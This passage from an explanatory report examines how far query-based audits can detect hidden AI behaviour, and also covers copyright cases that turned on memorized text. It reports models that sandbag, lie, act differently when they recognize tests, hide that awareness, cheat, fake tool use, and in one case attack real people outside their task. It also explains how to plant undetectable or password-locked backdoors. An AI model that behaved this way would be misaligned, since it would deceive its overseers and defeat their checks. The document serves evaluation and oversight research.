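| Chat, plus an internal adjustment meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% | No |

The three best tools are query-only, meaning they don't need access to the model's internals. But they need control over the format of the conversation, which commercial providers often don't allow. For the novelist's expert, the relevant figure is closer to 35.5% than to 58%.

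Petri lowered the overall rate but changed which behaviors the agent noticed. The agent noticed that a model deferred to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 investigations with Petri's summaries, and in 17 without them. It noticed a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 37 with the summaries and 60 without. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent relied too much on the summaries and explored less on its own, so running the two tools separately might work better.

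The agent's success in finding a behaviour depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker protection against confession, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations and given the stronger protection. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, made little difference on another group, and lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points on the two groups with stronger protection. Over all 56 models, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

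An internal tool could find a good clue even when the agent failed to identify the behaviour. In one case, the model faked solutions to coding problems, and the tool picked out features related to the format of programming contests. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. The success rates therefore measure the tool and the agent together, and a more capable agent might get more out of either kind of tool.

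AuditBench also contains no clean models, so it measures true-positive rates but not false-positive rates. An agent can succeed with one correct guess out of ten, even though the other nine may be wrong.

### A game with innocent models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a game with FAR.AI and Anthropic that measured false accusations. Taylor and colleagues report that one team prepared five models. Two of them deliberately underperformed on at least one test. The other three were benign, but two of those had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to arouse suspicion. The investigators could compare each model with a small one they knew was benign.

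In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the models' internal activity, and they relied mostly on the transcripts and prompts. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models further. The table gives the probability they assigned to each model's being a sandbagger:

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
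|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They would have got three right by calling every model benign. After the first phase, they wrote that they were confident Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Yew was a copy of their small comparison model, padded to appear larger, so they expected more of it and took its ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones. The extreme percentages are probably exaggerated, because the auditors had to put at least 90% on every sandbagger to win.

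Varying the prompts misled the investigators most. They expected only a sandbagger's score to jump under some prompts, but benign models' scores jumped too, sometimes under prompts unrelated to the task. Different models responded to different prompts, and Cedar improved less than some benign models did. Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. The internal probes pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless double negatives in other models, so the investigators didn't trust them.

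Training a model on one correct solution to a problem from a test and then rerunning the whole test worked better. Cedar's scores rose sharply on many tests. The investigators ran out of time to try this with Oak on the test it was failing, but its score rose by about 35 percentage points in a later check. Benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was holding back. Further training is more useful for finding out what a model can do than for finding out whether it was hiding that ability.

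This kind of training requires more than query access, although some providers sell fine-tuning for certain models. It also requires a correct solution to train on, which the tester may not have for a dangerous task.

The investigators did much better in an earlier trial with simpler models, where they caught one of two sandbaggers from its transcripts and accused no benign model. The final game had only five models and one team of investigators, which is too small a sample to estimate an error rate for future audits. But it shows that experienced people with 160 hours can confidently clear sandbaggers and accuse benign models.

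### Planted secrets and natural ones

Query-only methods matched or beat internal ones in the games run by Cywiński's and Sheshadri's teams, but misled the investigators in the AISI game. One difference is that investigators in the first two games had to find what a model was hiding, while those in the AISI game also had to determine whether it was hiding anything. A secret word or a political bias tends to appear in some answer if the auditor asks enough questions, and the auditor can recognize it, but a deliberately wrong answer looks the same as an honest one.

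Planted secrets may also be easier to find than natural ones. Planting one usually takes brief training on a narrow subject, which can leave concentrated traces in a model's internal activity. In an early draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues got unrealistically good results when they used methods that examine this activity to find the secret word. They then mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation during training, and the advantage disappeared. Aims that emerge over long commercial training may leave more diffuse traces.

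But planted secrets may also be harder to find than those a model withholds by accident, because the teams in these games trained their models to resist questioning, and the AISI team designed its models to fool the investigators. Taylor and colleagues add that a real sandbagger might write out its reasons before answering, which could reveal the sandbagging.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied open models from Chinese developers that often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them falsely. The models sometimes answer correctly, which shows that their weights encode the facts. Casademunt and colleagues wrote 90 questions on 12 such subjects, with more than 1,500 true facts to look for in the answers.

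Ten ordinary answers to each question from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model contained 26% of the facts. After the model was fine-tuned on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, its answers contained 73%. Since the examples mentioned none of the facts, they must already have been in the model. Methods that only query the model also helped. One of these, which works through an ordinary chat interface, is to show the model accurate answers to other questions before asking. It also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

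Having the model write the user's next message worked over 90% of the time on two of the planted secrets, but it made the Qwen3 models' answers less honest. So a method's success rate on planted secrets is a poor guide to how well it will work on natural ones. The censored models may be a fairly easy case, because Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully to questions that they always refused. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about facts that a model never reveals.

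### Detecting a lie from unrelated questions

A tester who can't check an answer may still be able to tell whether the model is lying. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, count an answer as a lie if it is wrong and the model gives the right answer to the same question under ordinary conditions. Their test works as follows:

1. Take a conversation that ends with the suspect answer.
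2. Add one yes-or-no question from a fixed list of 48, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie, and record the reply.
3. Return to the suspect answer and repeat with the next question, so that earlier replies don't affect later ones.
4. Feed the 48 replies into a simple classifier, which estimates the probability that the suspect answer was a lie.

Many of the questions have nothing to do with the suspect answer, and some are meaningless. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,792 answers from GPT-3.5, about half of them lies, then tried it on other kinds of lie without retraining it:

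| Source of the lies | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, instructed to lie about new subjects | Over 0.99 |
| Four versions of LLaMA-30B, fine-tuned to lie | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| Five versions of LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 in role-play with a reason to lie, such as making a sale | 0.76 |
| A model agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

The test worked best when the model had instructions to lie and worst on the subtler cases, which are closer to what an auditor would meet. Using log-probabilities instead of yes-or-no replies raised the AUC for detecting agreement with a wrong suggestion from 0.42 to 0.74. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that the classifier's output closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. The classifier can therefore miss a model that lies once and then stops, and wrongly flag one that has instructions to lie but hasn't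 yet done so. The threshold for calling an answer a lie varied between settings, and choosing one requires labelled examples of lies from the model under test.

These models date from 2023, and later studies of related methods disagree. In the AISI game, follow-up questions and attempts to get the models to incriminate themselves didn't help, because sandbagging models made incriminating statements no more often than benign ones. Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. This method performed nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these subjects. Asking the model to confess was less reliable, and the 8-billion-parameter model confessed to inaccuracy more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

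None of these methods detects an omission. If the chatbot summarizes the novel correctly but leaves out the ferryman, it has said nothing false.

### When the model recognizes a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in each. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. It may have done so without concluding that it was being evaluated or changing its behavior.

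Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring how test awareness affects what the model does. In 43% of audit transcripts, signs of test awareness in Mythos 5.2's internal activity were connected to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) cites these figures from the company's report on the model in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, but objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

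Someone who sees only a model's text will usually miss that it has recognized an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions.

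Suppose a model has a harmful habit that appears in 5% of ordinary conversations. If it behaves the same way in tests, 100 test conversations have a 99% chance of showing the habit at least once. Now suppose it suppresses the habit whenever it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes 80 of the 100. The other 20 conversations have a 64% chance of showing it. If it recognizes 96, the chance falls to 19%. A tester who doesn't know how many conversations the model recognized can't tell which of these figures applies. Complete suppression is the worst case, but an auditor looking for a hidden aim has to allow for it. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, gives this as a reason for letting outside evaluators see a model's internals.

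There is some evidence that recognition changes behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a note that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The note cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on a single task.

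A tester with query-only access can run the same comparison. If the added line changes the model's behaviour, its good behaviour in obvious tests is weak evidence of how it behaves in use. If the behaviour stays the same, the model may be consistent, or it may have recognized the test without being told.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people outside the task that AISI had set it. In replays, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests that it believes the situation is simulated.

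## What follows when a search finds nothing

A tester usually learns more from a search that finds something than from one that finds nothing. Suppose a test detects 10% of the books that a model has memorized and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A detection multiplies the odds that a book was memorized by 10/0.1, or 100, which raises a 50% probability to 99%. An empty result multiplies the odds by 90/99.9, or about 0.90, which lowers a 50% probability to 47%.

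A search that finds nothing rules out only what it would probably have found. When the novelist's expert fails to extract a passage, for example, the model may still have memorized it, because models memorize far more text than sampling extracts.

According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), behavioural tests put a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound unless the model cooperates. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies this to Google DeepMind's argument that low test scores showed a model was incapable of scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers don't share. The review objects that a model with even modest strategic awareness would have the means and a reason to do badly on such tests. The argument therefore assumed part of what it was supposed to prove.

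### Counting clean queries

An empty search has a definite statistical value if the tester draws queries at random from real use. If each query has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance that n queries all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

| Clean queries | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
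|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. If one of the n queries fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), researchers at OpenAI, note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 100,000 samples give a 95% chance of catching at least one event with a true rate of about 0.003%. For systems that could cause severe harm, *Lessons from External Review* gives a typical requirement of about one failure in a billion, and adds that no known method can demonstrate this for conventional safety-critical systems through query-only testing. By the same arithmetic, it would take three billion queries without a failure. At GPT-6.1 Sol's launch prices, with 200 tokens in and 200 out per query, they would cost about $7 million,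 and someone would have to check every answer.

The bound also assumes that the tester recognizes every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles, and 10,000 answers with no detected failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.06%.

Repeating prompts doesn't help as much as drawing new ones. A tester who sends 100 prompts 100 times each makes 10,000 queries but samples only 100 situations. If no answer shows a failure, up to 3% of situations in real use could still cause failures every time.

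Asking each question only once can also miss answers that a model gives rarely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the corresponding figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

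Some of that rise could come from the automated judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would flag 63% of the requests. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests the judge makes fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's answers. The results still show that a clean greedy test is weak evidence about a product that samples its answers, especially when users can ask repeatedly.

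### When use differs from the test

The 3/n rule bounds the failure rate for the mix of queries in the test. If no kind of query is more than w times as common in real use as in the test, the bound for real use is 3w/n. With w = 10, a test of 10,000 queries with no failures is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 300,000 failures in 100 million uses. If some kind of query never appears in the test, the result puts no limit on how often the model fails on it.

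Developers can reduce the mismatch by testing on past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They then compared the rate of each kind of misbehaviour in these replies with its rate after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

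The researchers' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the test software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error for any category would have been about 2.5-fold. A tester therefore has to match the product's tools and settings as well as its users' questions.

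Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, so Sheahan and Carroll tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. They found that 95% of the predictions based on it were within about 11-fold of the real rate. But for six categories connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. So public conversations can give an outsider a rough idea of how often an ordinary chatbot fails, but they are a poor guide to how often an agent does.

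### Hidden triggers

A trigger is the extreme case of a mismatch between test and use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested in little snow but whose owner lives where it snows constantly. In the paper's formal setup, the unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one except on triggers, which make up a share ε of test queries and a larger share δ of real ones. L is the difference between the average harm on triggers and on other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

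Suppose ε is one in 100,000, δ is 10% and the unsafe model causes the maximum harm on every trigger. The real risk is then 10% for the unsafe model and zero for the safe one. A test of 10,000 random queries has a 90% chance of containing no trigger, in which case the two models give identical results. A tester who then guesses that the risk is 5% will be wrong by five percentage points whichever model it is.

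Srivastava proves that for m random test queries, no method of estimating the risk can have an average error below

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

for both models. In the example, this is about 2.3 percentage points. It is lower than five mainly because the proof is conservative. The bound falls as m grows, since a trigger becomes more likely to turn up. To have a probability of at least 1 − η of seeing one, the tester needs about

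ln(1/η)/ε

queries. For a 95% chance with ε at one in 100,000, that is about 300,000, which is the 3/n rule in reverse. They would cost about $720 on GPT-6.1 Sol, so money isn't the main obstacle. The tester doesn't know ε and can't tell whether 300,000 queries are enough. A model that recognizes tests is a particularly bad case, because ε may be close to zero however many queries the tester sends.

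Testers don't have to sample at random, however. They can choose each question in light of earlier answers. For these adaptive testers, Srivastava scatters the triggers randomly over all possible inputs, so that every new question has the same chance ε of hitting one. The minimum error is then

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this is only about 0.0002 percentage points. Triggers scattered this way are, on average, as rare in real use as in the test, so the tester misses only a tiny risk. This result does not show that an adaptive tester can overlook a 10% risk.

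Srivastava adds a cryptographic assumption to get that stronger conclusion. The model checks whether two parts of an input match under a secret function, and only someone in the deployment environment can produce matching pairs on demand. Every real input can then be a trigger, while a tester with a realistic amount of computing power does almost no better than guessing. The protection disappears if the tester can compute the function, because they can then easily make a matching pair.

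*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar limit without cryptography, for query-only procedures that must judge every possible agent correctly. An agent might misbehave in only one context, so the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the context's length. With ten possible values at each of 20 positions, the minimum is about 10²⁰. Few audits, however, need certainty about every possible agent.

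### What the result for internal access assumes

Srivastava also gives a positive result for testers who can see inside the model. They use a probe that reports whether a trigger is active. The probe's quality, γ, is its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. To estimate the real risk to within r, with a probability of at most η of a larger error, it is enough to have

(18/(γ²r²)) × ln(12/η)

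samples of real use, and as many test samples. For a probe with γ = 0.8, an error of at most five percentage points and 95% confidence, that is about 62,000 of each.

The theorem assumes a working probe, and finding one is the hard part. It also assumes the tester has samples of real use, which the query-only testers in the other theorems don't have. A tester with such samples could run the model on them and count the failures. By a standard bound, about 740 samples would be enough for the same precision without a probe. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of realistic queries than for the value of internal access. A probe would still help with failures that don't show in the output, such as sandbagging.

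It is an open question whether such probes exist for real models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a detector that needs no information about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. But its evaluation used synthetic prompts, including some groups designed to be close to a trigger. That makes detection easier than it would be for an auditor who doesn't know where to look.

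### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a trigger that someone has planted on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, without the bank noticing. Their first construction uses digital signatures, which anyone with a public key can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce:

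1. The company trains an honest classifier and creates a pair of keys.
2. It adds a check that treats the insignificant digits of an application as a signature on the rest.
3. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's decision. Otherwise, the classifier works normally.
4. The company uses its secret key to sign the applications of paying customers.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor that a tester could set off only by forging a digital signature. They also give constructions that hide a backdoor from testers who have the weights and the training data.

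| What the tester has | Models covered | Assumption | What they prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | No efficient tester can find an input on which the honest and backdoored versions differ |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain lattice problems are hard | No efficient tester can tell whether the model has a backdoor |
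| Weights and training data | Random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type | Finding certain hidden patterns in random data is hard | No efficient tester can tell whether the model has a backdoor |

One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on them, although nobody has proved they exist. Lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid, are the basis of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

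The results for testers who have the weights are limited. In the signature construction, someone reading the weights still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor, but might notice the signature check. The other two constructions hide the backdoor completely by tampering with the random numbers used in training, but they cover only simple networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that they need weights drawn from a known random distribution, which pre-trained models don't have. Others have extended the idea to language models, but only with a form of code obfuscation that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) pursues stricter concealment that doesn't depend on limits to the tester's computing power.

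The query-only result applies more easily to a commercial chatbot, because the developer could run the signature check in ordinary server code instead of building it into the weights. A query-only tester couldn't find the check in either place.

An owner may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the input and averaging the classifier's outputs, which works if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. However, a dishonest developer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that withstands it. Further training is not a reliable way to remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a backdoored network that ordinary training leaves unchanged.

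### Do worst cases describe real models?

All these proofs concern models that somebody designed to defeat the tester. Srivastava acknowledges that the proofs don't show that typical models have hidden triggers. An honestly trained chatbot that gives bad medical advice will probably give it in response to many related questions, so a tester who samples enough of those questions will find some of the bad advice.

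Some ways of planting a backdoor also can't produce the worst case. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds training examples in which inputs with the trigger get one response and other inputs get another. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that training which installs a rule this way is itself a method of learning the rule from examples, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn and both failed when it was cryptographically hard.

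Kaneko's result is little help after a search that finds nothing, because the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor and the tester has none. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

A dishonest developer can defeat query-only testing without cryptography, by hiding a behaviour behind a password. A random password of 12 lower-case letters has about 10¹⁷ possibilities, far too many to guess through an API. So the reply makes the 3/n bound more believable for accidental failures, as long as the test resembles real use. It does not help when the developer has a reason to hide something, as a provider does when the novelist is suing it.

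### Searching with a purpose

Directed search is a better way around the adaptive bound, which assumes that triggers follow no pattern. Real triggers are often meaningful, such as a topic, a date or a type of user. An auditor who guesses the topic can find, in a few dozen queries, a trigger that random sampling might miss in a million. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a secret loyalty to a politician in several models. Their fixed sets of audit prompts did not expose the loyalty until the auditors knew which politician it served.

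An empty result from a directed search doesn't give a failure rate, because the queries aren't a random sample and the 3/n rule doesn't apply. The tester can instead measure how often the same search succeeds on models with planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent, for example, had a 35.5% success rate with ordinary chat. If a search has that success rate and no false alarms, an empty result lowers a 50% prior probability of a hidden behaviour to 39%. Even this reduction assumes that the planted behaviours are as easy to find as the real one.

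Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, combine directed search with a probability estimate, using only the model's text:

1. Generate random prompts by a fixed recipe and score how severe the behaviour is in each answer.
2. Keep the prompts with the most severe answers, for example the top 10%.
3. Make random variations on them, and accept only those whose answers are at least as severe as the cutoff.
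4. Repeat with higher cutoffs until some answers reach the target, then multiply the shares kept at each stage.

If the tester keeps the top 10% three times and a fifth of the last group reaches the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%. Direct sampling would need about 15,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer. Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations. They applied the method to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models.

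Eshra and colleagues measured excessively long answers, and on the open models also repetitive ones. Both come in degrees, so a somewhat long answer can lead the search towards a very long one. A search for a password gets no such feedback, since a guess with 11 correct letters gets the same normal answer as a guess with none. The prompts are also artificial strings of tokens, and the researchers warn that their estimates don't show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

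### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A clean test may contain near misses. If a model refuses a dangerous request but had a 1% chance of answering it, counting the refusal as a simple success throws away useful information. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to predict failures in much larger numbers of queries:

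1. Draw a sample of queries, for example 1,000, from the kind of use to be forecast.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
3. Take the ten highest values and convert each to −ln(−ln p).
4. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the number of queries in which one such value should turn up.
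5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. In practice, it means that the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks towards zero by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. In the following invented example, the factor is two-thirds:

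| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Its natural logarithm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | −13.8 | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | −9.2 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | −6.1 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | −4.1 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | −2.7 | Forecast |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. Yet the forecast is that a million queries would include one that causes the behaviour about once in every 15 times it is asked.

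Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous error. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. Since 72% of the errors were smaller than tenfold, the rest must have averaged more than a thousandfold. Developers can use these forecasts as warnings, but they shouldn't judge a model safe to release because a forecast is reassuring.

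The method is also hard to use with text-only access. Most of the experiments used log-probabilities to measure how likely the model was to produce a particular harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled 100 to 500 answers per query, and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. But a few hundred samples are too few to measure very small probabilities. In the invented example, 100 answers to each of the 1,000 questions would probably contain no failures, so there would be nothing to fit a line to.

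Angell and colleagues developed a way to estimate smaller probabilities with fewer samples. They adjust a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the adjustment by comparing each answer's probability under the original and adjusted models. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The novelist's expert could not use the technique on a commercial model, though its developer could, because it requires access to the model's internals.

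Forecasting therefore extracts more information from a clean test than the 3/n rule does, but only about further use of the same kind. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in user behaviour, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. The method also depends on a gradual progression from near misses to failures. If a behaviour requires a password, every query without it can have an elicitation probability of zero, and the forecast will stay at zero until somebody types the password.

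## How courts and data protection authorities use query evidence

Courts and regulators have mostly worked with simpler evidence than the tests above, often a handful of prompts and replies. The same chat log can be good evidence on one legal question and nearly useless on another. A court may ask whether a model contains a copy of a work, whether users can get the work out of it, or whether the developer trained on it. A data protection authority may ask whether anyone could obtain a person's details from the model.

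### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, and Munich Regional Court I largely upheld the claim on November 11, 2025. One question was whether the models themselves contained reproductions of the lyrics. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) describes GEMA's evidence, which came from its own sampling of ChatGPT. The prompts were as simple as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos", a German hit. ChatGPT replied with the lyrics, sometimes exactly and sometimes with small changes.

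Comparing a work with a model's output from a simple prompt can prove that the model memorized the work, according to the headnotes to LG München I's judgment *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). PwC's *LG München* reports that the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics at issue were too long and complex. The court did not accept OpenAI's objection that ChatGPT only strings together likely words and doesn't always give the same reply.

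The research mostly supports the court. A request for a chorus gives the model little more than the song's title, so the rest of the words have to come from somewhere else. A long run of exact words is far too unlikely to be luck. Varying replies don't undermine this evidence. If the model has a 30% chance of producing a lyric, seven replies in ten will differ from it on average, but 30% is still far higher than chance could explain.

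The reasoning is less secure for short texts. The court judged length and complexity by eye, whereas a researcher would want a matched comparison that tried the same prompts on songs released after the model's training cutoff. That would hardly change the result for a full verse, but it might for a short chorus built from stock rhymes, so a later court should be careful about applying the Munich approach to four lines of a jingle. The comparison also proves memorization only if live search was off, since the model could otherwise retrieve lyrics posted online, with or without permission.

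Accounts of the judgment differ on how much the court relied on knowing the training data. PwC says the lyrics were in it, while Meese writes that the comparison convinced the court even without knowledge of the specific training data. This difference matters when citing the ruling. If a developer admits training on a text, the output only has to show that the model retained it. Otherwise, the output must also prove that the text was in the training data. A long match can prove this, but it can't identify which copy the developer used.

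The court then held that lyrics a model can reproduce are fixed in it, and that this makes the model's version a reproduction under copyright law. Queries can establish that a model can reproduce lyrics, but not in what form its weights encode them, and no experiment can decide whether such an encoding is legally a copy. Wyczik (2025) argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the legal blog IPKat, that the court mistook training for copying.

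The simplicity of the prompts also mattered because the court, though it held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, accepted that responsibility could pass to a user who provokes them. An expert who extracts a novel by getting past a model's refusals, as Ahmed and colleagues did with two of their four models, has good evidence of memorization but lets the developer argue that the expert caused the copying. The novelist's expert should therefore try plain requests first and report those results separately.

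The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose how it had used them and pay damages. The judgment is not final. Hogan Lovells' undated case page, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

GEMA has since won most of a second case in the same court, against the music generator Suno, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte* reported on July 31, 2026. The court again found memorization. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court heard academic research on extraction and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly. The comparison is reasonable for a song that the model can reproduce but misleading for the training data as a whole, because anyone can open an MP3 and hear the song, while most training texts never come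 back out of a model. For the same reason, research showing that models in general memorize can explain why an output matches a particular work, but it can't substitute for finding such a match.

### Getty's photographs and watermarks

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided Getty Images v Stability AI, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty had dropped its main claim, which concerned training, for lack of evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the model was an infringing copy brought into the country. The judge disagreed, because the model does not store or reproduce Getty's photographs.

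According to The Freelance, the Suno ruling directly contradicts the Getty ruling. The two do conflict on the law, but the evidence also differed. GEMA's case relied on particular works that the models had reproduced, while Getty's remaining copyright claim did not. The judge's finding in Getty is plausible for the photographs in that case but would be wrong if applied to every image, since Carlini, Hayes and colleagues recovered near-copies of some training images from Stable Diffusion.

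Getty won a narrow part of its trademark claim because some early versions of the model generated pictures with its watermarks. Such a watermark works much like a string planted in training data to test for its use, though nobody intended it as a test. Its appearance is hard to explain unless the training data contained many pictures with that mark, but it doesn't show whether any particular photograph was among them.

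### Regurgitation in American courts

Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey, sued Meta over the training of its Llama models. Meta did not dispute that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries, so nobody needed a membership test. The main question was fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying, and it depended partly on whether Llama's output could replace the books. Even with prompts designed to make the models reproduce their training text, experts got no more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books. In June 2025, the judge accepted that this was too little to matter and ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors had not produced evidence of harm to the market for their books.

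A negative query test suited that question because a reader looking for a free copy also has to rely on sampling, even though sampling can miss most of what a model has memorized. The result also agrees with research that used the weights, in which Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B could readily reproduce only about 0.13% of Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. The judge's finding is therefore sound for these books, though it would have been wrong for *Harry Potter*.

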